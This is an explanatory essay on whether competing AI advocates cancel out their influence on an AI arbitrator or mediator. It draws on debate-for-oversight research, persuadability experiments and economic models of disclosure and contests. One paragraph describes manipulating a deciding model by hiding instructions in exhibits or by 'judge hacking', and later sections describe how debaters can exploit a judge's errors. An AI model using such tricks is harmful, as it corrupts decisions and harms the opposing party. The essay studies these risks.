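# When Both Sides of a Dispute Use AI Advocates: Does Their Influence on an AI Mediator or Judge Cancel Out?

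## The question: two AI advocates and one model that decides

People in legal and commercial disputes now commonly use AI systems to write their submissions, and courts and arbitration bodies have begun to use AI to summarize cases or draft decisions. When both happen in one dispute, a language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) reads two documents that other language models wrote to persuade it. Each party has an *advocate*, the AI system that writes or optimizes its submissions, and a *deciding model* reads both sides and gives a verdict or proposes terms. Lawyers have long defended adversarial procedure by arguing that two partisans keep each other in check. Whether two AI advocates also do this, so that their influence on the deciding model cancels out, depends a good deal on what "cancels out" means.

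In an invented case, a contractor renovated a kitchen for $60,000. The homeowner has held back the last $20,000 because several floor tiles cracked and the work finished five weeks late. The contractor answers that she pressed him to lay the tile before the subfloor was dry and changed her cabinet order halfway through. In this example, an arbitrator with all the facts and unlimited patience would order her to pay $12,000.

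The two agree to let an AI arbitrator decide on documents alone. The contractor gives his emails, photographs and invoices to a paid legal AI product. Its draft opens with the homeowner's message telling him to go ahead with the tile, and omits a moisture reading his own crew took the same morning. The product then writes twenty versions, tries each on a model similar to the arbitrator and submits the one that does best, a technique called best-of-N. The homeowner uses a free chatbot, which writes one competent letter that covers the cracks and the delay but omits the cabinets. The AI arbitrator reads both submissions, writes three pages of reasons and awards the contractor $16,000.

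That award alone doesn't show where the extra $4,000 came from. It may have come from the contractor's better advocate, from chance, or from a general tendency in the deciding model to side with tradesmen over customers who change their minds. The case goes only slightly beyond current practice. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* already handles two-party, documents-only construction and commercial disputes, though a human arbitrator reviews the AI's draft and issues the award.

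### Judges, arbitrators and mediators

Once the parties have agreed to arbitration, an arbitrator can bind them much as a judge can. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency that administers both arbitration and mediation, says the arbitrator's decision is binding and neither party can withdraw alone. The United Nations convention on mediated settlements, by contrast, defines a mediator as a third person "lacking the authority to impose a solution". Some mediators only help the parties to talk. Others, known as evaluative mediators, offer an assessment that the parties are free to reject. An AI mediator that reads two submissions and proposes terms is closest to an evaluative mediator.

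In arbitration, a party addresses the tribunal. In mediation, according to WIPO's guide for prospective users, *Mediation*, the party must convince or negotiate with the other side, even when the mediator carries the messages. The homeowner can reject a proposed settlement of $16,000 if she expects to do better in court. That option limits how much a clever submission can get out of her, and she doesn't have it before an arbitrator.

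Most of the evidence on AI advocates comes from verdicts, so applying it to mediation requires allowing for the differences between the two. Research on AI mediators has mostly examined questions other than the influence of AI advocates. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) gave people in a dispute a human mediator, an AI mediator or no mediator, and found that the AI suggested significantly more trade-offs than the novice humans did. That is evidence of how well a model mediates, but very little evidence of how it holds up when an AI optimizes each side's messages. The field is also young. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) reports no earlier published study in which a confidential language model acted as an intermediary between two real parties and proposed binding new terms for both to accept or refuse.

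### What an advocate can change

The choice of facts is probably the advocate's most powerful tool in a case decided on documents, since much of the file consists of what the parties decided to send. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) provides some indirect support for this. Researchers ran simulated civil trials and removed one component at a time. Removing the facts that the court had established lowered the total score for the simulated judgment from 5.47 to 4.95, while removing the search for relevant statutes lowered it only to 5.09.

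An advocate also chooses the arguments and their wording. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, distinguish between outdoing a rival advocate by raising a point the rival missed and doing so by making the same point more convincingly. A new point gives the judge more to consider and may well improve the decision, while better phrasing only makes agreement more likely. The contractor's lawyerly prose and his email about the tile might move the award by the same amount, but only the email gives the arbitrator information about the kitchen.

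Length is a cruder way to influence the deciding model, and its effect varies by model. When Suttle and Lillis counted the separate arguments in each submission, the advocate who made more of them won 59% of trials before the small open model Qwen3-8B and 43% before Google's Gemini 3 Pro, each in one of its reasoning settings. An advocate who knows which model will decide can use this difference, but one who doesn't may lose by padding a submission.

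Finally, an advocate can write to manipulate the model instead of arguing the case. It might hide an instruction to the arbitrator in an exhibit, or repeat a phrase that raises the model's estimate of a party's credibility. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* cites earlier work in which people exploited AI negotiators through adversarial prompting and simple persistence. Researchers use the term *judge hacking* for winning a judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of by being right. The term also covers tricks subtler than hidden text.

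### Three meanings of "cancel out"

The claim that the two advocates cancel out can mean that the average outcome is the same as it would have been without them, that outcomes are no noisier than without them, or that the side with the stronger advocate wins no more often than its case deserves. *Noise* here means variation between cases of equal merit or between repeated runs of one case. One of these claims can be true while another is false, as six more invented kitchen disputes show. All six have the same facts as the one above, so the right award in each is $12,000.

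| Dispute | Side with the stronger advocate | Award to the contractor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contractor | $17,000 |
| 2 | Homeowner | $8,000 |
| 3 | Contractor | $15,000 |
| 4 | Homeowner | $6,000 |
| 5 | Contractor | $16,000 |
| 6 | Homeowner | $10,000 |
| Average | | $12,000 |

None of the six awards is right, but their average is exactly right, so an official who audited only the average would find nothing to correct. Contractors with the stronger advocate received $16,000 on average and those with the weaker one $8,000, a difference of $8,000 in a dispute over $20,000. The advocates' influence canceled out across the group because each side happened to have the better software three times. If contractors could generally afford better advocates than homeowners, the average would move to about $16,000 and the awards would become more uniform. Awards could also vary as widely as in the table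 if all six pairs of advocates were evenly matched and the arbitrator was erratic, though neither side would then gain anything from its advocate.

The scatter is harmful too. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein compare judgment to target shooting, where a biased team's shots land together in the wrong place and a noisy team's shots land all over the target. As an LSE Blogs review (2022) of their book *Noise* puts it, noise "doesn't cancel itself out". The homeowner in dispute 1 still overpaid by $5,000, even though the contractor in dispute 4 received $6,000 too little.

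A judge can also seem fair because its verdicts are random. Suttle and Lillis measure *persuadability*, which is how far a judge's verdicts depend on which advocate argued a side, regardless of the merits. A judge who tossed a coin would score zero, because no advocate would do better than any other. Something like this seems to have happened with the smallest OpenAI model in their experiment, GPT-5-nano on its minimal reasoning setting. It had the lowest persuadability of the 20 judge set-ups, but it changed its verdict in 58% of trials when the researchers swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, compared with 11% for the steadiest judge. Part of such instability can come from *position bias*, a tendency to favor a side because of where its argument appears, and part of it has no consistent direction.

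The principle that a decision-maker must hear both sides has little point unless hearing them can change the result, so Suttle and Lillis want a judge to be persuadable, though not unduly so. They found that the stronger advocate had an advantage with every model they tested. That advantage is not in itself proof of injustice, because much depends on whether it came from points that deserved to count.

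### The merits and the model's own leaning

If the two advocates cancel each other out, the deciding model reaches the outcome it would have reached without them, which may not be the outcome the merits support. The two outcomes could differ widely in the kitchen case. A model that habitually reads delay clauses strictly might award $7,000 in every such dispute, however evenly matched the advocates are.

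One way to find a model's leaning is to give it the facts without any arguments. When Suttle and Lillis did this repeatedly, their judge set-ups returned their most common answer in 71% to 97% of runs, so most of them leaned fairly consistently towards one answer before seeing any advocacy. The 15 cases came from appeal courts in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, and at least one judge had dissented in each. In the contested trials, where advocates were assigned at random, a model still significantly preferred one party in 40% to 93% of the cases, depending on the judge set-up and how the researchers had briefed the advocates.

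Those preferences often went against the party that won in the real court. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget and advocates who had not seen the original arguments, significantly favored one side in 13 of the 15 cases and agreed with the court in about half of those. Under the same conditions, Mistral's small reasoning model Magistral had a significant preference in eight cases and never agreed with the court. Position bias may account for part of the disagreement, because the real winner was always the first-named party, and the majority of a divided court can be wrong on the merits. Even so, these results make it unsafe to assume that a model on its own will favor the legally better side.

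A leaning can also improve on human judgment. In *Judge AI* (2026), the legal scholar Eric Posner and a coauthor gave language models a version of a real case and varied how sympathetic the defendant was and how strong the precedent was. Human judges had responded to sympathy, which the law treats as irrelevant. The models mostly decided as the human judges did but disregarded sympathy. Before such an arbitrator, a homeowner would gain nothing from an advocate who dwells on her hard year, and many lawyers would call that correct. Good or bad, though, a leaning applies to everyone who appears before the same model, and two perfectly balanced advocates would not change it.

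### Debate and consultancy

Much of the experimental work on paired AI advocates was designed to study how people can supervise AI, not how to settle disputes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way for people to supervise AI systems whose answers are too hard to check directly. Two AI systems each state an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss. This relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, honesty is the winning strategy, and the judge learns the truth from two systems rewarded only for winning. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a one-sided comparison called *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one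 answer, which is wrong half of the time, and the judge may ask questions. The debaters were human, and the judges could not read the story under discussion. The judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

For a disputant, consultancy resembles a case in which only one party has an advocate, so the comparison gives a rough idea of how much an opponent can undo. In that experiment, adding an opponent cut wrong answers from 26% to 16%, a real gain but some way short of a complete offset. The researchers were measuring accuracy, though, and the contractor wants to win. Even if the judge is right 84% of the time, he still has a worthwhile chance of winning when he is in the wrong.

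Debate experiments also tend to leave out what worries a disputant most, which is that the other side may have a more capable advocate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides, which fits a method that assumes equally capable debaters. Some newer designs resemble litigation even less. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one system propose an answer and let the other agree with it, whereas no advocate in the kitchen case would agree with the other side.

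### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic theory can identify the conditions under which rivals' efforts to persuade cancel out, such as when both sides have equal access to the facts or need equal resources to persuade. Testing whether actual language models meet those conditions requires experiments.

Experiments that put unequal AI advocates before AI judges give the cleanest measure of the *advocate gap*, the difference in persuasive strength between the two sides. Suttle (2026) explains why in *Judge Dread?*, an article for Irish lawyers. If chance decides which advocate argues which side, one advocate's extra wins must come from its arguments rather than from the judge's preference for a party. Hard legal cases have no agreed answer, so this design cannot show how many verdicts were wrong. Debates over questions with known answers can, but they rely on reading tests, programming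 problems and logic puzzles, where the truth is far more definite than in a dispute over the fair price of a cracked floor.

Both designs usually use advocates without training them further. In training experiments, the advocates learn from the judge's verdicts over many rounds, which is closer to what might happen if thousands of firms tuned their products to one popular AI arbitrator. Studies of shopping agents, bargaining and mediation add financial outcomes, and some allow a party to walk away, but there is usually no legal right at stake.

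Research on human judges has a longer history and includes real lawyers of unequal skill, but people and language models may be misled by different things. Courts and arbitration bodies supply the only evidence from actual disputes. The parties in those disputes choose their own advocates, and a party with a strong case may also be able to afford better software, so a higher win rate for well-equipped parties could reflect both the advocate's effect and the strength of the case.

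## Theory: when rivalry between advocates brings out the facts

An early result in the economics of rival advocates favors adversarial procedure. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) studied parties who try to influence a decision maker with information the decision maker can verify. They found that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition between them can reduce or remove the decision maker's need for background knowledge and strategic skill. This could help when an AI arbitrator's judgment is in doubt, but real disputes only partly meet the conditions the result depends on.

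### Three documents and a naive judge

Suppose that nobody in the kitchen dispute contests the cracks or the delay, and that on those facts alone the arbitrator would award the contractor $10,000 of the $20,000. Three other documents could change the award. The homeowner's message approving the tile would add $4,000, the crew's moisture reading would subtract $4,000, and the homeowner's change to the cabinet order would add $2,000. With all three in the file, the contractor gets $12,000, which is the right figure. The arbitrator is naive, meaning that it accepts every document it receives and draws no conclusion when one is missing.

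| Documents in the file | Award | Who would gain from completing the file |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | $10,000 | Contractor |
| Message and cabinet order | $16,000 | Homeowner |
| Moisture reading | $6,000 | Contractor |
| All three | $12,000 | Nobody |

If the file leads to an award above $12,000, the homeowner has a reason to add what is missing, and if it leads to a lower one, the contractor does. Each has copies of everything and can submit it without the other's help, so neither can keep the award away from $12,000 for long. The right award, $12,000, is therefore the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome that neither party could improve for itself by changing its own submissions. This holds even if the arbitrator is gullible and neither party is fair-minded.

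A shrewd judge can get the same result from one party. If the arbitrator knows that tilers take moisture readings and that this contractor must have kept his readings, it can treat a missing reading as a bad one, so the contractor gains nothing by withholding it. Milgrom and Roberts therefore concluded that competition may be unnecessary when the judge is sophisticated and well informed. If the judge lacks those qualities, competition is not generally enough unless the parties' interests are opposed in the right way.

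### When a condition fails

Now suppose the homeowner doesn't know about the moisture reading. The contractor leaves it out, nobody corrects the file, and the naive arbitrator awards $16,000. The contractor gets the same inflated award as in the original example, without best-of-N or any skill with words. Courts address this problem by requiring each side to hand over documents to the other, which a quick documents-only procedure may not do.

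A weaker advocate can cause the same problem even when both sides have the same documents. If the reading is on page 212 of an attachment and the homeowner's free chatbot overlooks it, she is no better off than if she had never received it. The theory assumes that each party knows the facts, and a party who relies on an AI advocate meets that assumption only if the advocate notices which facts matter.

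Proof is another weak point. If the homeowner gave the go-ahead by telephone, she may later deny it, and $4,000 then depends on whom the arbitrator believes. Vaccari (2023) notes that a decision maker can rely on well-informed rivals when the effort and penalties involved in misreporting are enough to deter it. Language models make it easier to compose a detailed and plausible false account, though they don't reduce the penalty for being caught submitting one.

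In most disputes over money, the parties have opposed interests, but not on every point. If the homeowner paid part of the price in cash to help the contractor avoid tax, neither would disclose the receipt. The assumption of opposed interests fits mediation less well, because both parties can gain from a good settlement and both can lose from a failed one. A mediator also needs facts such as the lowest sum the contractor would accept, which only he knows and no document proves. The disclosure result therefore supports AI verdicts more strongly than AI-proposed settlements.

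In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show that when disclosure is costly, each party may reveal less because the other is present, which can leave the decision maker worse off than with only one party. A contractor with a favorable document, for example, expects the other side's evidence, on average, to move the arbitrator closer to what the contractor already knows, so he gains less by paying to send the document himself. When concealment or falsification is costly instead, the same expectation makes deception less rewarding, and under some conditions both sides reveal more.

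### More advocates, and advocates who search

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, asked when competition is certain not to reduce information, and began with an example in which competition does reduce it. Two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half of the consumers always buy the more promising drug, and the other half buy it only if its chance of working exceeds 50%. If both companies keep their evidence private, each sells to 25% of the market, and if both publish it, each sells to 34%. But a company that publishes alone sells to only 20% while its rival sells to 40%, so both keep their evidence private. If each company could publish evidence about the other's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

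Their general result depends on the same difference. Competition never leaves the decision maker with less information than collusion would, whatever the senders want, if and only if each sender, acting alone, can bring about every more informative outcome that the group could produce together. If all senders also have access to the same evidence and one side's gain is always the other's loss, they reveal all the available information. The kitchen dispute fails this test wherever only one party holds the records. The model also assumes that no sender can drown out the others with useless messages, which is a strong assumption now that a language model can produce a thousand pages at very little cost.

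Laboratory evidence gives the theory some support. Wu and Ye's experimental paper, also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, compared one sender with two competing senders who spoke in turn and in public. The two competing senders revealed more information in total than the single sender did.

In these models, gathering evidence takes no effort. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, considered who will look for evidence when searching does take effort, the decision maker cannot see how hard anyone searches, and pay can depend only on the final decision. Under such a contract, a neutral investigator who has found the go-ahead message gains nothing by also finding the moisture reading, because the two documents offset each other and return the award to where it was before he started. Two partisans who gain from moving the award in opposite directions both have a reason to keep looking.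 The decision maker therefore gets more information from them than from one unbiased agent, or pays less for it. Kim (2014), in *Partisan Advocates*, extended the analysis to contracts that reward the information itself and also found partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents.

This argument is probably weaker for AI than for lawyers. A model told to search a file for points on both sides does not work for a wage, and running a second search costs little. The argument may still hold for the companies that build AI advocates, since few customers will pay for software that finds evidence against them.

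### Advisers whose biases cancel

A theorem in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the idea of AI advocates canceling each other out. A user has to choose an action without knowing the state of the world. Several AI advisers have more information than she does, but none shares her goals exactly. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor consults medical models from rival drug companies. Each model's goal combines good treatment with sales of its own company's drugs. Because the companies compete for the same sales, the biases cancel, and the average of the models' goals is the doctor's own goal.

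To state the condition, write u(a, y) for the user's payoff, between 0 and 1, when she takes action a in state y, and Uᵢ(a, y) for the payoff of adviser i. There must be non-negative weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

Let ε be the distance between the user's goals and the closest weighted mix of the advisers' goals. If a perfectly aligned adviser could lead the user to her best action, then in every equilibrium her expected payoff is at most 2ε lower than it would be with that adviser.

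To prove this, suppose one adviser switches to the policy a perfectly aligned adviser would follow. The user then takes the best action, regardless of which adviser switched. In equilibrium no adviser gains from switching, so each one values the aligned outcome no more than the equilibrium outcome. Adding up these comparisons with the weights wᵢ shows that the weighted mix of the advisers' payoffs is also no higher under the aligned outcome. This mix is within ε of the user's own payoff for both outcomes, so the aligned outcome can be at most 2ε better for her.

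Advocates in a dispute have different goals from the doctor's advisers. Collina and colleagues say they do not assume their advisers are trying to be chosen as winners. Suppose the judge's payoff is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, while each advocate's payoff is 1 if its side wins, whatever the facts. Any weighted mix of the advocates' payoffs then depends only on the verdict, so it gives a verdict for the contractor the same value whether or not he deserves to win. But that verdict is worth 1 to the judge if he deserves to win and 0 if he doesn't, and any single number is at least ½ away from one of those values. So ε is at least ½, and the theorem gives no guarantee because the permitted loss of 2ε covers the full range of the judge's payoff.

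Even a slight stake in the right answer restores the guarantee. Suppose each advocate's payoff is 99% about winning and 1% about a right verdict. One side always wins, so when the two payoffs are added, the part about winning is a constant and the rest is 0.02 times the judge's payoff. Subtracting the constant and multiplying by 50 gives the judge's payoff exactly, so ε is zero. The weights now add up to 100 instead of 1, which, as Collina and colleagues note, does not affect this theorem. But such large weights make the guarantee fragile, because they also magnify any unrelated interest an advocate has. An interest worth 0.01, such as keeping a case going for the fees, becomes 0.5 when multiplied by 50.

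Even when the guarantee is empty, two advocates who only want to win won't necessarily mislead the judge. The three-document argument works when the parties care only about money. Part of the proof also still holds. If neither side would win more often by switching to an honest policy, and every win for one is a loss for the other, then each side must already be winning as often as it deserves. Contractors as a group would get their fair share of verdicts, but the wrong contractors might get them. The advocates' influence would therefore cancel out only on average, as in the six invented awards. Even this result requires a judge who knows both advocates' policies and responds to them as well as possible.

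Collina and colleagues also tested whether a mix of imperfect models can match a user's goals. They gave a language model 100 variations of a prompt and compared the results with a target set of ratings. The best weighted mix had about half the squared error of the best single variation on ethical judgments, and less than a third on films. But every variation was meant to produce sincere ratings, so there is no reason to expect their errors to resemble the slant of a hired advocate.

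### Unequal budgets and the case for silence

*Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (Gundogan and Bastopcu, October 2026) allows one side to say more than the other, a possibility these theories leave out. In its model, two senders watch a process that switches at random between state 0 and state 1. They can only report truthfully, but each decides how often to report each state, within its budget. One wants the receiver to believe the state is 1 as much of the time as possible, and the other wants it to believe the state is 0. The receiver either accepts the latest report until another arrives or ignores all reports and always guesses 0, which is the better guess without any information.

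If the sender who favors state 1 reported only state 1, the receiver would do better to ignore it, so the sender must spend some of its budget on reports of state 0, which hurt its own side. When the opponent also reports state 0, the first sender needs fewer of these reports and can spend more of its budget on reports of state 1. A partial reply from the opponent therefore helps the first sender. Gundogan and Bastopcu prove that if the sender who favors state 1 could succeed unopposed, the sender who favors state 0 should either stay silent or spend its entire budget.

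In their numerical example, the sender who favors state 1 has a budget of 2. Its opponent does best to stay silent if its own budget is below 2 and to spend everything if it is above 2. But being the weaker side doesn't determine which choice is better. If the first sender's budget is 3.5, the opponent does better to spend everything than to stay silent once its own budget reaches about 1.3. If the first sender's budget is 1.1, the opponent does best to stay silent however much it could spend. Only the side that the receiver's default guess already favors can benefit from silence in this way.

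With no reply, the receiver's payoff is 0.30, the same as if it ignored every report. With a full reply, the payoff is about 0.33 when both budgets are 2, and it rises towards 0.38 as the replying sender's budget grows. When the two senders have 8 units of budget between them, the receiver does best with a split of 3.5 and 4.5, and its payoff falls back to 0.30 if either sender has too little. This supports giving both sides roughly equal resources, at least in this example.

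A homeowner is in a somewhat similar position when the contractor has to prove his claim. If she files a thin reply with two or three awkward documents, she may make his one-sided claim look like a complete record. But the receiver in the model infers nothing from silence, whereas a real judge may treat an unanswered claim as a concession. *Competition in Information Disclosure* supports the opposite advice. In its model, rivals compete for a receiver's business by disclosing information about their own proposals, and a sender who faces a stronger opponent discloses more aggressively.

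One-sided persuasion can give a judge almost no help, even when it contains no lies. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, modeled a person who guesses whether each item in a series is zero or one, with advice from a single AI whose goal is to get as many guesses of "one" as possible. When the items are statistically independent, the person does no better than without the advice. When the items are related, the advice can raise the number of correct guesses by at most half.

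### Is lying harder than refuting a lie?

In the disclosure models, parties can withhold facts but not invent them. Irving and colleagues consider debaters who can do both, and claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They reason that a liar has to defend every point of a false story, while an honest opponent only needs to refute one.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) gives the example of a debate about a picture, of which the judge can inspect only one pixel. One debater says that the picture shows a dog and that a brown patch in the middle is the dog's ear. The other says the patch is a collar on a white cat. They make narrower claims until they disagree about the color of one pixel, which the judge can check. An argument over whether a subfloor was dry might similarly narrow to the time stamp on one photograph of a moisture meter. The method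 works only if each claim commits a debater to more specific ones and the judge can check the last of them.

To study when this succeeds, Kovařík and Carey built a simpler game called a feature debate. The world consists of a long list of features, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. The debaters take turns truthfully revealing one feature at a time, and the judge decides after N from each side. If the answer depends on N features or fewer, the judge reaches the right answer, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With one more relevant feature, the judge's error can be as large as the scale allows.

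Rivalry between advocates can fail to bring out the facts in several ways. Suppose a contractor wins only if he met all twelve conditions of a warranty, and the arbitrator will read ten exhibits from each side. If each condition needs its own exhibit, he cannot prove his case even when it is true, and the homeowner wins by not supplying the missing evidence. On other questions, each new fact reverses the answer, so whoever speaks last wins. A debater can also keep raising misleading objections that each take several rounds to answer, until the judge runs out of patience.

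Limits on length can mislead a judge even when the evidence is simple. The strengths of independent pieces of evidence add up when they are measured in log-odds. Suppose that on this scale the contractor has ten independent documents worth 1 point each and the homeowner has two worth 3 points each. A judge who read everything would favor the contractor by 10 to 6, but a judge who read only the two best documents from each side would favor the homeowner by 6 to 2. In general, the error equals the difference in total strength between the evidence each side had to leave out. Equally skilled advocates would not correct it, since both are already making their best case.

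Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether the order of argument makes a significant difference to who wins. If it does, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. By that standard, there is reason to doubt the verdicts of GPT-5-nano, the order-sensitive judge in Suttle and Lillis's experiment, even without examining its reasoning.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Answering a misleading objection takes the honest side time, but it can be done. The problem of *obfuscated arguments* is worse, because the honest side may be sure that a conclusion is wrong and still be unable to find the mistake. The false argument is then much harder to refute than to make. Suppose the contractor's advocate submits a 400-step analysis of the work schedule, which concludes that the cabinet change caused 31 of the 35 days of delay. The homeowner's advocate has good grounds to think that the true figure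 is about ten, but every step looks reasonable. If one step is wrong, challenging a step at random has a 1 in 400 chance of finding it. Questioning the contractor's advocate may not help, because it may not know where the mistake is either.

Prover-estimator debate, a later proposal from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, changes what the skeptical side has to do. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each of them a probability and does not have to say which is false. The prover then has to pick one estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. In the schedule dispute, the homeowner's advocate could give each step a 99.75% chance of being right, without identifying any error. If the steps are independent and all necessary, those estimates give the conclusion only about a 37% chance of being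 right.

The guarantee for this method holds only if small changes in the estimates don't change the main conclusion much. The 400-step schedule fails that requirement badly, since raising each estimate by a quarter of a percentage point takes the conclusion from 37% to certainty. An honest party would need a more stable argument for its own figure, perhaps one based on a few separate records that all support it. Some true claims may have no such argument. Arbitration also currently has no rule requiring an advocate to break its case into parts and defend whichever estimate it disputes.

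All these methods depend on the judge answering some small questions correctly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has sketched a debate protocol for a judge who is systematically wrong about some of them. One debater argues that a statement is true, and the other may overwrite the judge's answers to a limited fraction of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the first debater can win only with an argument that survives any set of errors of that size.

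A judge's error rate depends on which questions are counted. The judge might be wrong about only 1% of the questions people ordinarily ask, but debaters trained against it might steer nearly every dispute toward those questions. UK AISI acknowledges that a low error rate on ordinary questions would then not make the debate safe.

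## Theory: offsetting effort, noisier outcomes and unequal advocates

Theories of disclosure and debate deal with how much a judge learns from two rivals. In a simpler economic model, effort alone decides who wins, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Gordon Tullock used this model in 1980 to study the pursuit of privileges such as monopoly rights. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón lists litigation among its uses, with legal expenses as the effort. He also notes that a side's share of the effort can determine its share of the prize instead of its chance of winning. This version suits an arbitrator who can divide $20,000 between the two sides.

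### What each side spends and what it gets

Let the stake be V, the two sides' efforts G₁ and G₂, and their costs per unit of effort c₁ and c₂. Side 1 expects to gain V·G₁/(G₁ + G₂) − c₁G₁. It adds effort until one more unit brings in only as much as it costs, and side 2 does the same, so in equilibrium

V·G₂/(G₁ + G₂)² = c₁ and V·G₁/(G₁ + G₂)² = c₂.

If both sides have the same cost c, they make the same effort G, and each condition reduces to cG = V/4. Each side spends a quarter of the stake, and the odds stay even. In a dispute over $20,000, the contractor and the homeowner would each spend $5,000 and have the same odds as if neither had spent anything.

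Dividing one condition by the other gives G₁/G₂ = c₂/c₁. If a unit of effort from the contractor's advocate costs a third of what the homeowner pays for hers, he makes three times as much effort and wins 75% of the time. Each side now spends $3,750, but the homeowner has only a 25% chance of winning the prize.

If AI cuts the cost of effort to a tenth for both sides, the ratio of their costs stays the same, so neither their odds nor their spending changes. Each side gets ten times the effort for its money, and the arbitrator receives ten times the volume of submissions. Warnings of an AI-driven arms race in litigation rest on much the same logic. But if only the contractor's cost falls to a tenth, his chance of winning rises from 50% to 91%.

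These figures do not depend on the merits of the case. Corchón describes a version in which each side's effort counts in proportion to its prior chance of winning. In the kitchen dispute the right award is 60% of the stake, so the contractor's effort would count one and a half times as much as the homeowner's. With equal costs, the model gives an award of exactly 60%, or $12,000. The two sides' efforts offset fully, although each side still spends $4,800.

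Unequal costs multiply the odds by the ratio of the two sides' costs. If the contractor's cost is a third of the homeowner's, odds of 3 to 2 become 9 to 2 and the award is about $16,400. If the homeowner has the same advantage instead, the award is about $6,700. The two awards average roughly $11,500, so even when each side has the advantage equally often, the average award is slightly wrong.

The offset also depends on there being only two parties. In Corchón's example with three parties, all with the same costs, prior chances of 37.5%, 37.5% and 25% become 43%, 43% and 14%. A tile supplier with the weakest case might therefore do worse than it deserves.

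### How strongly the judge responds to effort

The less a judge's decision depends on effort, the smaller the advantage of the side with lower effort costs. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) uses a parameter r for how sharply the outcome responds to effort. In equilibrium, side A's chance of winning is 1/[1 + (c_A/c_B)^r], where c_A and c_B are the two sides' unit costs of effort. If B's unit cost is three times A's, A wins 75% of the time when r is 1, 63% when r is ½ and 50% when r is zero. The advantage also shrinks if unit costs rise with effort. If the total cost grows with the square of effort, the effective r is half what it would be with a constant unit cost.

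*Persuasion as a Contest* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2009) examines where such a formula might come from. Its judge is as naive as the arbitrator in the three-document example. In one version of the model, the judge's final odds are the product of three ratios: the judge's prior leaning, the advantage that truth gives in producing evidence, and the two sides' resources. If both sides have equal resources, the third ratio is one and doesn't affect the odds, but the judge's prior leaning still does.

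That result assumes that the judge's verdict varies smoothly with its beliefs. If the judge finds for the plaintiff whenever the probability that the plaintiff is right passes a fixed threshold, and both parties know the judge's leaning exactly, the side whose evidence is just strong enough wins every time. The outcome still depends on chance only if the parties are unsure of that leaning. They would be much less unsure about an AI arbitrator that anyone can test beforehand than about a human judge, so a small gap between the advocates could decide far more cases.

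Skaperdas and Vaidya also describe a contest in which cheaper search narrows the gap between the two sides. Each side can raise its chance of finding a persuasive document by spending more. In the simplest case, the plaintiff's chance of winning is ½ + (α/2)(h_P − h_D), where h_P and h_D are the plaintiff's and defendant's chances of finding a document and α, which is below 1, reflects how far a document moves the judge. If α is ½, a contractor who sues a homeowner wins 65% of the time when he has a 90% chance of finding his document and she has a 30% chance of finding hers. If cheap AI search raises those chances to 99% and 95%, he wins 51% of the time.

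AI could thus leave the contractor's advantage unchanged or nearly remove it, depending on whether extra effort keeps helping. Searching a fixed set of invoices probably stops helping fairly soon, but rewriting an argument to suit a particular model may keep helping for longer.

### Selected evidence and extreme claims

Advocates also choose which of their findings to submit. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, modeled civil litigation before a jury that starts out biased and treats selected evidence as if it were a random sample. In this idealized model, the jury still reaches the decision it would make with full information, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence.

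An invented example shows how selection by both sides can cancel out. Suppose that 60% of a large set of site photographs favor the contractor. Each side examines 100 at random and submits only those that help it, so the arbitrator receives 60 from the contractor and 40 from the homeowner. An arbitrator who naively treats these as a random sample correctly concludes that 60% of the evidence favors the contractor. If the contractor examines 300 photographs and the homeowner examines 100, the file contains 180 against 40, and the contractor's share rises to 82%. The contest model gave the same figure when his effort cost a third of hers. If she submits nothing, all the evidence in the file favors him.

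Whether more evidence also overcomes a bias depends on how the bias works. An arbitrator might start as if it had already seen 20 photographs favoring the contractor. The contractor's share is then 67% with 100 photographs examined on each side, but falls to 61%, close to the truth, with 1,000 on each side. If the arbitrator instead gives every photograph from a homeowner half weight, the contractor's share is 75% however many are examined. AI that lets both sides examine more photographs would therefore reduce the effect of the initial bias but not that of the discount.

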